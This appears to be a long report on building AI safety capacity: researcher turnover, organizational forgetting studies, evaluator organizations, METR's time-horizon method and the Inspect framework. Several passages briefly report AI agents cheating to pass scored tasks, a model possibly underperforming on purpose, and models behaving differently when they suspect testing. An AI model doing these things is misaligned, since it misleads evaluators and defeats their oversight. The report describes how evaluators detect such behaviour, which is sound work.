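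Knowledge of particular AI systems goes out of date even if people use it every day. Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS Research that the way they worked had "completely changed" in three years. A list of prompts that make one model misbehave may be useless on its successor. The ability to design a fair test, or to recognize when a surprising result comes from a bug, should last much longer. Someone with that ability and access to a new model can learn about it fairly quickly.

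People outside the AI companies have less up-to-date knowledge. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026), who chose to stay at universities, note that company researchers use models months ahead of anything the public can use. Chandar and Frazier worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

### People who leave

An organization can also lose a skilled person suddenly, most often to an employer that pays more. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracks 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 using publication records linked to US employment data. The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% during the 2010s and early 2020s. For those under 40, it rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021.

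At a rate of 3.4% a year, a university department that hired nobody new would lose 29% of its AI researchers to industry in ten years. At 6.6%, it would lose about half. About 70% of those who moved were still in industry five years after leaving. In 2021, the best-paid 1% of AI researchers earned about $1.9 million in industry, compared with $392,000 in universities, in 2015 dollars.

Akcigit and colleagues studied AI researchers in general, and their data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022, so rates for safety researchers today could be quite different. Not every departure is a loss to AI safety, since a professor who joins a company's safety team may do more useful work there, with better models and more computing power. But that professor can no longer evaluate the company independently and no longer trains students at the university. Outsiders may also learn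 less from the work. Three years after moving to industry, researchers published about 65% fewer papers a year relative to those who had moved between universities.

### AI assistance and learning

AI tools may affect how people learn skills and how well they keep them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterward, taken without the assistant, those who had used it averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant did not make people significantly faster. Those who asked it to explain ideas learned more than those who let it write the code.

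The quiz came right after the task, so it measured what people learned from one task and is weak evidence about learning over a career. It is relevant to AI safety because juniors in the field also learn largely by writing code and running experiments. If an AI assistant does that work, someone could finish a fellowship with a good paper but less judgment than the paper suggests.

Experienced people may lose skill as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% afterward. The study was not randomized, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some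 of the drop.

Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they could tell when the code was badly designed, while juniors often accepted it uncritically. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. These are impressions and forecasts, but if they are right, employers will have less reason to hire the juniors who would have become the next seniors. Training programs could respond by having fellows do some of their work without AI, even though it takes longer.

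### Decay, compounding and lead time

Good judgment decays slowly in people who keep using it. People have to keep renewing their knowledge of current models, which depends more on access to those models than on further training. For universities and nonprofits, losing people to better-paid jobs is probably a greater threat than people forgetting what they know.

Trained people do compound, because those who become senior can train others. But the growth comes in steps several years apart.

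Funders can fill junior posts within months and attract experienced people from other fields, who then need time to learn AI safety. They can do little to shorten the years a junior researcher needs to become senior. If that takes about four years, a funder who wants more senior researchers trained in the field in 2030 has to start paying for trainees and their supervisors' time in 2026.

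## Functioning organizations

A new team of fifteen skilled evaluators can't test an AI model in the three weeks before its release unless someone signs the contract with the developer, keeps the model's details secret, divides up the work and decides what the report will say if the testers disagree. An established organization already has people and procedures for these tasks.

### Testing a model before release

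If an AI company offers an outside evaluator three weeks with an unreleased model, its lawyers will first want a confidentiality agreement, preferably with an insured organization that it could sue. A registered nonprofit can sign once for all its staff, whereas fifteen freelancers would have to negotiate separately, and some might not finish before the three weeks ended.

The evaluator also needs secure computers, a log of who has used the model, and a rule about who may read a transcript in which the model explains how to make a virus more dangerous. If nobody has planned for these before the model arrives, arranging them will take several days away from testing.

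Once testing starts, one person might adapt the test tasks while another runs them and several more read the transcripts. Reading the transcripts matters because a score doesn't show whether the model was unable to do a task or a file was missing. If the team gives every model the same time limit and always has a second person check surprising results, it can compare a new model with the last one, which isn't possible when freelancers each use their own settings.

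The company may send an updated model halfway through testing, which makes some results obsolete. A manager then has to choose which tests to repeat and which to drop, and may need to take people off other projects.

Disagreements about results can be slow to resolve. One researcher may think the model did badly on purpose, while another blames a confusing prompt. They need an experiment to distinguish these explanations. If there is no time for one, somebody needs the authority to decide how the report describes the doubt. The company may also object to a draft, so it helps to settle beforehand which kinds of correction the evaluator will accept.

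An organization needs to keep paying its staff after the test, because freelancers would take other work and might not be available when the next model came.

### Do organizations forget?

Organizations usually get better at such work with practice. Economists have argued since 1990 about how quickly organizations lose that improvement when practice stops or people leave. Most of the evidence comes from ships and aircraft.

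During the Second World War, American shipyards built large numbers of Liberty ships, which were cargo vessels with a standard design. The yards needed far less labor per ship as they gained experience. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) tested whether old experience helped as much as recent experience, using a formula like the earlier one for a stock that decays:

E(t) = δ·E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is a yard's stock of experience at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the number of ships it built in the previous month, and δ is the share of experience it keeps from one month to the next. Researchers look for the value of δ that best fits the changes in productivity.

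Argote and her colleagues found that shipyards lost about 15% to 25% of their experience a month, according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post about the physicist César Hidalgo's 2025 book *The Infinite Alphabet*. At that rate, a yard that stopped building for a year would keep between 3% and 14% of what it had learned.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used the original records in the National Archives to account for differences in what the yards were building. The estimated rates of forgetting were much lower, and Thompson concluded that they might be zero. Hidalgo, however, gives Thompson's range as 3% to 6% a month. At 6% a month, a yard would lose half of its knowledge within a year.

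The yards may also have learned less than their productivity gains suggest. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 2001) found that they achieved some of those gains by letting quality fall. An AI evaluator that finishes each assessment faster than the last could be doing the same.

For *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard obtained Lockheed's records of the labor that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. Labor per plane fell to about one-sixth of its initial level by the 112th plane, then began to rise. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience from month to month, or 61% over a year. In this model, doubling a firm's experience cuts the labor per plane by 35% to 40%, so after a year without production the next plane would take roughly 40% more labor.

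This could have happened even if nobody at Lockheed forgot anything. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, so the company kept laying people off and hiring again. Its union contract let senior workers move into other people's jobs, and a single vacancy could lead to as many as ten moves. Many workers were therefore learning new jobs, even if they had been at Lockheed for years.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that earlier studies left out simpler explanations. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, which built the MD-80 airliner. Costs there and at Lockheed rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, explains that supervisors and managers took over the production line during strikes, so the companies kept people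 who knew how to build the planes.

Kleiner and his coauthors also built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Owners of grounded aircraft sometimes wanted parts taken from unfinished planes. The model closely matched the MD-80's costs without organizational forgetting. For the L-1011, they had no data on parts shortages and used a substitute, but forgetting again seemed less important.

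The strikes are weak evidence against Benkard, because strikers return to their jobs, while Lockheed's labor requirements rose over several years in which many workers changed jobs or left. Benkard had also tried to explain the rise by a 1977 strike, without success. The shortages are a better objection, because if workers were waiting for parts, some of the apparent forgetting was a supply problem and the estimated forgetting rate of 4% a month is too high.

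A forgetting rate of zero seems unlikely, though. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 attempts to improve quality at 295 suppliers to a carmaker and found that forgetting affected the gains.

### Departures and fading skills

The studies of ships and aircraft can't show how much of the loss came from people leaving and how much from people getting out of practice. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, could separate the two because they knew which paramedic attended each of about 140,000 ambulance calls in Mississippi. They measured how long each call took, adjusting for factors such as the type of injury and the location.

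Ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, or 24% after a year. After three months, 77% of the past experience of paramedics who stayed still counted, compared with 37% for those who had left. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover and the rest to fading skills.

| Setting | Experience lost per month | Experience left after a year |
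| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships, 2007 estimate as Hidalgo reports it | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| L-1011 airliners | 4% | 61% |
| Mississippi ambulances | about 11% | 24% |

The last column excludes any experience the organization gains during the year, and it doesn't measure how much worse the work gets. A paramedic with 50% more experience completed a call only about 40 seconds faster, compared with an average of 36 minutes. An ambulance company could therefore lose most of its experience and slow down by only a few percent, while a smaller loss would have hurt Lockheed much more.

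These rates should not be applied directly to AI safety, where researchers seldom do the same job 250 times, but they help show why small groups are fragile. Using the ambulance figures, a team of six people with equal experience would retain 77% of its past experience after three months if nobody left, and 64% if two people left at the start. In a team of sixty, two departures would only reduce the figure to 76%.

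The calculation treats all staff alike, which is too optimistic for a small group. If only one of the six understands the security system, or knows why the team stopped trusting a certain test, losing that person could stop the work. Kleiner and his coauthors' results suggest that a group can come through an interruption quite well if the people who direct the work stay. A funder worried about forgetting should therefore probably spend more on keeping a few key people, and on having a second person learn each essential job, than on refresher courses for everyone.

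Changes in what an organization works on can also make its experience less useful. Lockheed built a shorter version of the L-1011 in the same plants as the original, but Benkard estimated that the two versions shared only about 70% of their production tasks. AI evaluators face a similar change whenever a company releases a model that works in a new way.

### Why organizations can't grow at once

A sudden rise in demand is a bad time to train new staff. Suppose a team of ten takes on twenty newcomers, each of whom needs a day a week of an experienced colleague's time. Training them takes up the equivalent of four people, so the team does 40% less work until the newcomers become useful. If they contribute nothing for two months and then work at half the speed of the others, the team needs a little over three months from their arrival to make up the lost work. In a crisis that lasted six weeks,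 the team would have done more work by hiring nobody.

Software engineers have known since Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late project makes it later. Hiring people who already know the job shortens the delay, but every organization in the field will be looking for them at the same time.

Growth also changes what the organization needs. A founder can keep track of eight people's work in person, but with thirty needs managers, a pay scale and some way of deciding which projects get computing time. Somebody has to run the hiring rounds and find office space. Without a head of operations, this work falls to the senior researchers, who have less time to interview candidates or supervise new hires.

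The shortage of heads of operations may matter less to the smallest groups. Marius Hobbhahn worried about finding operations staff before he founded Apollo Research in 2023, but soon stopped worrying, because many good candidates wanted to join the field and other nonprofits offered administrative help to new groups. Perhaps a larger nonprofit can handle payroll and accounts for a new group of five, while a group of fifty needs someone who can build its own systems.

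### Starting a group or joining one

Hobbhahn wrote about Apollo's first months in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023). He admitted he was biased because he had just started such an organization. He thought it was normally much wiser to join an existing group, learn from its senior people and help it grow. But he was turning away applicants he thought could do useful work, and saw other organizations and training programs do the same.

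He guessed that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them. The lower figure was for people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the higher figure was for people who would need up to six months and a good mentor. He had no solid method for either figure. He also noticed that AI safety groups could hire people who were useful from their first day, and thought this was a bad sign, since employers in most industries expect to spend months training new staff.

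Speed was another reason for founding new groups. Hobbhahn thought the field might need to grow tenfold every two years, and doubted that existing organizations could manage more than tenfold every four years. He suggested funding groups of up to five people for a year, at $100,000 to $300,000 per person. If a group failed, its members could look for jobs elsewhere with the experience they had gained.

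Critics of starting new AI safety groups argued that the field lacked mentors and good research plans, so the groups would have nobody to lead them. A proponent replied that people learn to lead research by doing it, and that a new group could start by repeating or extending other people's work. Many of the best mentors already had comfortable jobs at large AI companies, where they had little reason to take on newcomers.

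Several organizations have appeared since. Hobbhahn had said he would fund the work of a researcher called Jesse on a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. A month later, Jesse Hoogland and others announced Timaeus, a nonprofit devoted to that work. METR separated from its parent organization, the Alignment Research Center, at the end of 2023. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, and Goodfire, a venture-backed interpretability company, followed in 2024. Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, which aims to build safer kinds of AI, in 2025.

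The field has still grown far more slowly than Hobbhahn wanted. The number of technical researchers described earlier doubled between 2022 and 2025, while tenfold growth every two years would have multiplied it by more than 30. He was right that there was room for more organizations, and Apollo is a good example. But his argument that founders lose little if they fail depends on their having few better options. That was more plausible for rejected applicants than it is for experienced researchers today, who could instead supervise juniors at an established group that is short of supervisors.

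For most people, joining an existing organization looks like a better choice than starting one, especially if the organization has fewer than a dozen members, because Kenna and Berche's results suggest that each additional colleague helps the most in groups of that size. Starting a new organization makes more sense if it will do something that existing ones can't or won't do, as Apollo did.

### Building the UK AI Security Institute

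The British government wanted to be able to test advanced AI itself, and couldn't join an existing group to do so. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge in June. The taskforce's first progress report, published in September, says that when he arrived the department employed only one researcher working full time on frontier AI.

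In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, and in 2025, when it took its present name, it had more than 100. In November 2024, 19 months after the government announced the funding, the institute and its American counterpart published the results of tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

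Few public bodies in a technical field have grown as quickly as the UK AI Safety Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, strongly supported it, and it could pay some technical staff up to £145,000, far more than most civil servants earn. It also recruited people who could lead research from the start, including Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, Jade Leung from OpenAI, and Yarin Gal from the University of Oxford.

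Some of this capacity existed before the institute. Some of the institute's senior staff had already worked on AI safety elsewhere, and in its first months the taskforce hired outside groups, including the team that became METR. If ten governments tried to do the same at once, they would compete for many of the same people.

### Closing the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study the long-term prospects of civilization. It began with a few researchers and grew to several dozen. Toby Ord worked there, and Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* while directing it.

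In 2018 Coefficient Giving promised the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) more than £13 million. But FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and in 2020 the faculty stopped it from raising funds or hiring. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on April 16, 2024.

In FHI's final report, the researcher Anders Sandberg blames a poor fit between a small institute that liked to move quickly and a faculty with strict rules and slow decisions. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, FHI's staff still had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it. Sandberg also thinks FHI should have worked harder on its relationship with the faculty. This is one side's account, and the faculty has said little publicly about its reasons.

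Much of what FHI built survived elsewhere. Its AI governance group left in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, which trains newcomers through its own fellowships. Jade Leung helped found the group years before she joined the UK institute. Owain Evans, who studied AI safety at FHI, now leads a research group in Berkeley called Truthful AI. FHI's books and papers are also still available.

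The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) can no longer offer anyone a job. Its Research Scholars Programme, which paid people early in their careers to spend two years finding out what to work on, no longer exists, and philosophers, computer scientists and biologists no longer meet daily in its offices. A university that hired several of the same people would still need to rebuild most of this.

### How early to start

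Gradual decay is a smaller problem for organizations than sudden loss. A group with regular work and stable leadership probably loses little from year to year, and later research has questioned the shipyard data behind the highest estimates of forgetting. But a departure or a dispute with a host institution can undo years of work. This is a reason to have several organizations that don't all depend on the same university or funder.

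Organizational capacity builds on itself as long as there are enough supervisors. An established group can train its own managers, and some of them go on to found new groups, as governance researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute did.

With enough money, an organization can have a legal entity, an office and a payroll service within weeks, but building a team that can handle a difficult test takes much longer. The UK institute needed about a year and a half, even with a prime minister's support and the ability to hire senior people from elsewhere. A government or donor without those advantages should allow at least two years.

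## Research tools and computing power

A safety team needs testing software, test tasks and computing power to run the models. Anyone can now download the UK AI Security Institute's main testing software in a few minutes, though the institute itself needed about a year and a half before it could test an unreleased model. The tasks preferably come with human baselines, which are records of how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. Interpretability researchers also need software for examining a model's internals. Work on dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, may require machines with no internet connection and rooms that only approved staff can enter.

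### One evaluation, step by step

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR measures length by how long a human expert would take, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours.

Staff first connect the model to METR's software. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and work out any quirks in the API. For a model that anyone can download, they look for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

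They then choose a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands and see the results. They try the scaffold on a small practice set of tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. A poor scaffold can make a good model look weak. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the progress in AI coding during 2025 came from scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, and criticized METR for not testing them. METR's own description lists both among its options.

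The main test uses a larger set of tasks, and the agent attempts each one six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR needs the most computing power for this test, because an agent that runs out of its allowance may fail a task it could have finished. The runs should take about a day, but often the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty, and METR has to restart some runs.

A program scores the runs. Some agents cheat to get a passing score, so METR searches for suspicious runs by hand, with keywords and with language models, and several people review the runs it flags. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

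Finally, METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs for a task, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, h is the time horizon, and k determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance for a two-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task.

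None of this requires looking inside the model, but interpretability tools do. The defense think tank RUSI (2026) distinguishes open models, which anyone can download and inspect, from closed ones, which outsiders can reach only through a controlled interface. An outside team can practice on open models at any time, but needs a company's permission to study the internals of a closed one.

### Inspect, a shared tool

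Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running tests like METR's. It gives a model a task, runs the tools the model calls for, scores the result and saves a detailed log. A researcher can run the same test on models from different companies and compare the results. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests, according to the institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*.

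JJ Allaire, the founder of Meridian Labs, created Inspect, and the institute made it open source in May 2024. The institute still publishes it, and more than 240 people have contributed. Its users include METR, Apollo Research and government bodies besides the institute. Apollo abandoned its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, which had features Apollo said would have taken it months to build. METR wrote its own software, Vivaria, in 2023, but METR (2026) reported in January that it had moved to Inspect. Both organizations had spent money building software that a free tool soon replaced, though their engineers probably learned a lot from writing it.

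A testing team needs more than Inspect. The institute's Engineering Playbook, published in June 2026, divides the equipment into five layers:

- Evaluate, the software that runs and scores tests
- Isolate, the sealed environments in which agents work, with stricter containment for riskier tests
- Connect, a system that records requests to AI companies' models and controls their cost
- Run, the machines and data that researchers use every day
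- Scale, the means to run the largest downloadable models on a supercomputer.

The institute spent two years building its own version. It says most teams attempting serious evaluations have had to build much of this from scratch.

Testing software needs constant upkeep because companies keep changing their models and interfaces. The UK AI Security Institute released two versions of its Inspect testing software, *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026) on May 20 and *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) on September 26, which are 47 version numbers apart, or about one every three days. An evaluator that didn't update its copy for a year would probably have to do so before testing a new model, but the update would be free. If the institute stopped maintaining Inspect, the software's license would let others take over, but someone would have to pay the engineers.

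A new user of shared software may write a test or fix a fault that helps everyone else, and these improvements attract more users. METR, for example, has built an open-source platform for large evaluations on top of Inspect and contributes to Inspect's code.

But a fault in a shared tool affects everyone who relies on it. If an error in Inspect made agents fail certain tasks, METR and the institute could both underestimate the same model's abilities, and their matching results would seem to confirm each other. Evaluators could guard against this by repeating a few important tests with separate software.

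Mistakes in widely used results can spread too. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in how it fitted its curves, and the correction lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By then, many people had used the old figures in their own forecasts.

### How tests become too easy

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the index's real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The index is probably more informative now, because a test that nearly every agent fails can't show which agent is better. It will become less informative again if scores approach 100%.

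METR's first set of time-horizon tasks, published in March 2025, had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded it to 228 and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. In a progress report the following month, METR (2026) described even the larger set as "nearly saturated".

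The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't. Suppose two agents have time horizons of 40 and 80 hours, and the hardest part of the test is 20 tasks of 16 hours each. With k equal to 1 in the formula above, the first agent would complete about 14 of the 20 and the second about 17. Luck could easily account for that three-task difference, even though the second agent's time horizon is twice the first's.

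The uncertainty for real models grew just as large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that human times for the longest tasks were more often guesses than measurements. On May 8, 2026, just over three months after introducing the expanded set, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

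METR published its update on November 20, more than six months after the notice, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best agents can now complete work that would take a person about a week, and that the time horizon has been doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would have more than tripled while METR had no reliable way to measure the strongest models.

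The six months may overstate how long it takes to write new tasks. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* asked whether METR had given this work low priority or had trouble hiring people to do it, and called for tasks that take between 16 hours and five days to complete.

METR also wanted to test judgment, which its older tasks mostly left out because a program had to score them. Faisal cites the investor Ramez Naam, who compared METR's trend with company data on real work. At an 80% success rate, Naam put the time horizon at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Adding more tasks of the same kind, even longer ones, would not have explained that gap.

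In one of the new tasks, models design AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then score. In another, models grade philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they did worse at this than people. There are still only a few such tasks.

METR has also begun to rely on other kinds of evidence. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two AI models to use. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This method can compare models even when both are very capable, but every new comparison takes skilled people's time.

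When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied mainly on one demanding research task, a questionnaire and an interview with Anthropic's researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Outsiders can check much less of these assessments than they could of the original time-horizon results. Working this way also makes METR more dependent on companies' permission, which, unlike test tasks, it can't stockpile.

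A test can also lose its meaning if a model suspects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

### What money can buy in a week

An evaluator with money can rent computing power within days, and can often pay an AI company for each request to its model without owning any chips. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. If the companies withdrew this access, donors could pay for most of it as long as the models were sold to the public.

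Setting up a large computer takes longer than renting computing power. For most of its first two years, the UK institute relied on AI companies' interfaces and a small computing cluster, according to AI Tech Connect. It now also uses Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that went live in June 2025. AI Tech Connect's *AISI on Isambard-AI* reports that the supercomputer has about 5,400 chips and that the government spent £225 million on it. The machine lets the institute run large downloadable models without depending on a company. But chips bought years before a crisis will be slower than those on sale when the crisis comes, so most evaluators would do better to keep a reserve of money and an agreement with a supplier.

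Human baselines are much harder to buy. METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, so times of 4 and 9 hours give 6 hours. The table below shows the minimum required for 30 new tasks if three people complete each one at an assumed $100 an hour. It leaves out failed attempts and the work of writing and checking the tasks.

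| Length of each task | Expert hours | Pay | Shortest possible wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 180 | $18,000 | 2 hours |
| 16 hours | 1,440 | $144,000 | 2 working days |
| 40 hours | 3,600 | $360,000 | 1 working week |
| 400 hours | 36,000 | $3.6 million | 10 working weeks |

The shortest wait assumes that 90 suitable people can start on the same day, and finding them could easily take longer than the work itself.

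The last row matters because a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If the best agents can do a week's work now, a set of tasks meant to stay useful until late 2027 should include some that take people around ten weeks. Timing people on those tasks would also take around ten weeks, and spending more money wouldn't shorten that, which helps explain why most of the human times in METR's new set are estimates.

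Estimated human times make time horizons less exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts raised time horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Rough baselines may therefore be good enough to show how fast AI is improving, but they are a poor basis for a rule that applies once a model reaches, say, a 40-hour time horizon.

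Money also does little to speed up setting up secure facilities. An evaluator can buy a locked room and disconnected computers quickly, but a government has to approve the room and vet the staff before they can handle classified information there, which usually takes months. Evaluators who expect to do such work should apply well before they have a model to test.

### Can AI build the tools on demand?

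AI coding agents have made software for testing AI models much quicker to write. ErnestScribbler, who doesn't work for METR, reanalyzed its results with code written almost entirely by AI. An evaluator can probably get a new scoring program or a connection to an unfamiliar model within a day, so it has little reason to build them years in advance.

ErnestScribbler's analysis still depended on METR's data about human performance. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best contractors, the doubling time could be wrong. A coding agent could have written the code to check this, but ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for the data.

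AI is also less useful for deciding what to test. Models designed evaluations for METR's new task, but none was good enough for METR to use. METR rated the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. At that rate, models may soon be able to draft usable tests, though someone would still have to check that a test measures what it is supposed to.

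### What to keep ready

Test tasks become outdated fastest. METR's first set lasted about a year and the expanded set about three months, so a large store of tasks built in 2026 would be poor preparation for a crisis in 2030. It would be better to keep employing a small group that writes tasks all the time and has a list of contractors ready to attempt them. The group could also write some tasks far too hard for current models. Software breaks more often than tasks become outdated, but repairs are cheap when many organizations share them.

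People can build on each other's tools when they share them freely, as they do with Inspect. Test tasks benefit much less from sharing, because a published task and its answer may end up in a model's training data. For this reason, METR keeps many of its tasks private, and a new evaluator can download Inspect but may have to write its own tests.

Computing power and standard software take days to obtain, so a reserve fund is enough for them. A good new set of long tasks takes months to build, and METR's experience suggests allowing at least six. Evaluators should also allow months for approval of a secure facility, and then keep that approval current.

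## Written knowledge and knowledge that stays in people

Codified knowledge is knowledge that someone has set down in words, code or diagrams. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgment that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. A new evaluator can quickly download most of the field's writing, along with tools such as Inspect, but it can't acquire in that way the experience that makes an older evaluator distrust a surprising score.

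### What the field has written down

Papers report experiments and arguments, and the code published with them lets others repeat the work. Test protocols specify which tasks to use, how many attempts to allow and what counts as a pass. The leading AI companies describe in their safety frameworks the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Standards turn common practice into requirements that a regulator or customer can cite. Courses present the material in an order beginners can follow.

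A paper or report may take months to write, but a second copy costs almost nothing, and a thousand people can use it at once. When a researcher leaves a university for a company, the university loses their judgment but keeps access to their papers. Published work is also hard to lose because many computers hold copies, while an internal report on one organization's shared drive is much easier to lose.

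Published research on AI safety is growing quickly. A count of the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences, found 2,328 on safety. Three-quarters of the safety papers are from 2025 and 2026.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
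| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The annual number of papers rose 111-fold, but from a base of only nine, and the conferences grew more than fourfold over the same period.

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers rose about 15-fold, while the estimated number of full-time technical safety researchers doubled. Most of the new papers came from people outside the known safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to such an organization or to a safety funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text could be retrieved had such a link. Many of the other authors probably work on safety only part of the time.

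The compilers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and sort the paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The boundaries are blurry. A paper about why models invent facts could fit either of the first two classes, and an abstract that mentions safety because the subject is fashionable may look much like one from a serious safety project.

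The count also leaves out reports, blog posts and preprints, where a lot of safety research appears. It includes 657 papers on interpretability but only 9 on control, the work of keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to. So the count is a better measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of how much the field has written.

### What weapons designers couldn't write down

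The best-known study of how a field might lose its tacit knowledge is about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". The drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of how to make one. They present their evidence again in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*.

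Nearly fifty current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories described in interviews how designers worked. In the 1980s, designers used computer programs of up to a million lines, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured size of the explosion came within 25% of it. They relied on judgment to decide which parts of a program to trust. One designer tried to write this judgment down in a classified textbook but couldn't. Newcomers learned it by working beside senior designers, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of good designers in the country in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

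Other countries' attempts to copy the American bomb are a second source of evidence. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team, none of whom had worked on the original, had to repeat the calculations and experiments and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain had a manual and more than twenty people who had been at Los Alamos, but took five years. British engineers never found a way to stop the explosive castings from shrinking unevenly, and filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

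These dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union if contact with experienced people mattered most, but Britain spent less, and both countries had to produce plutonium, which would have taken years even for a team that knew everything about bomb design. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the dates can't show how long design alone takes to learn.

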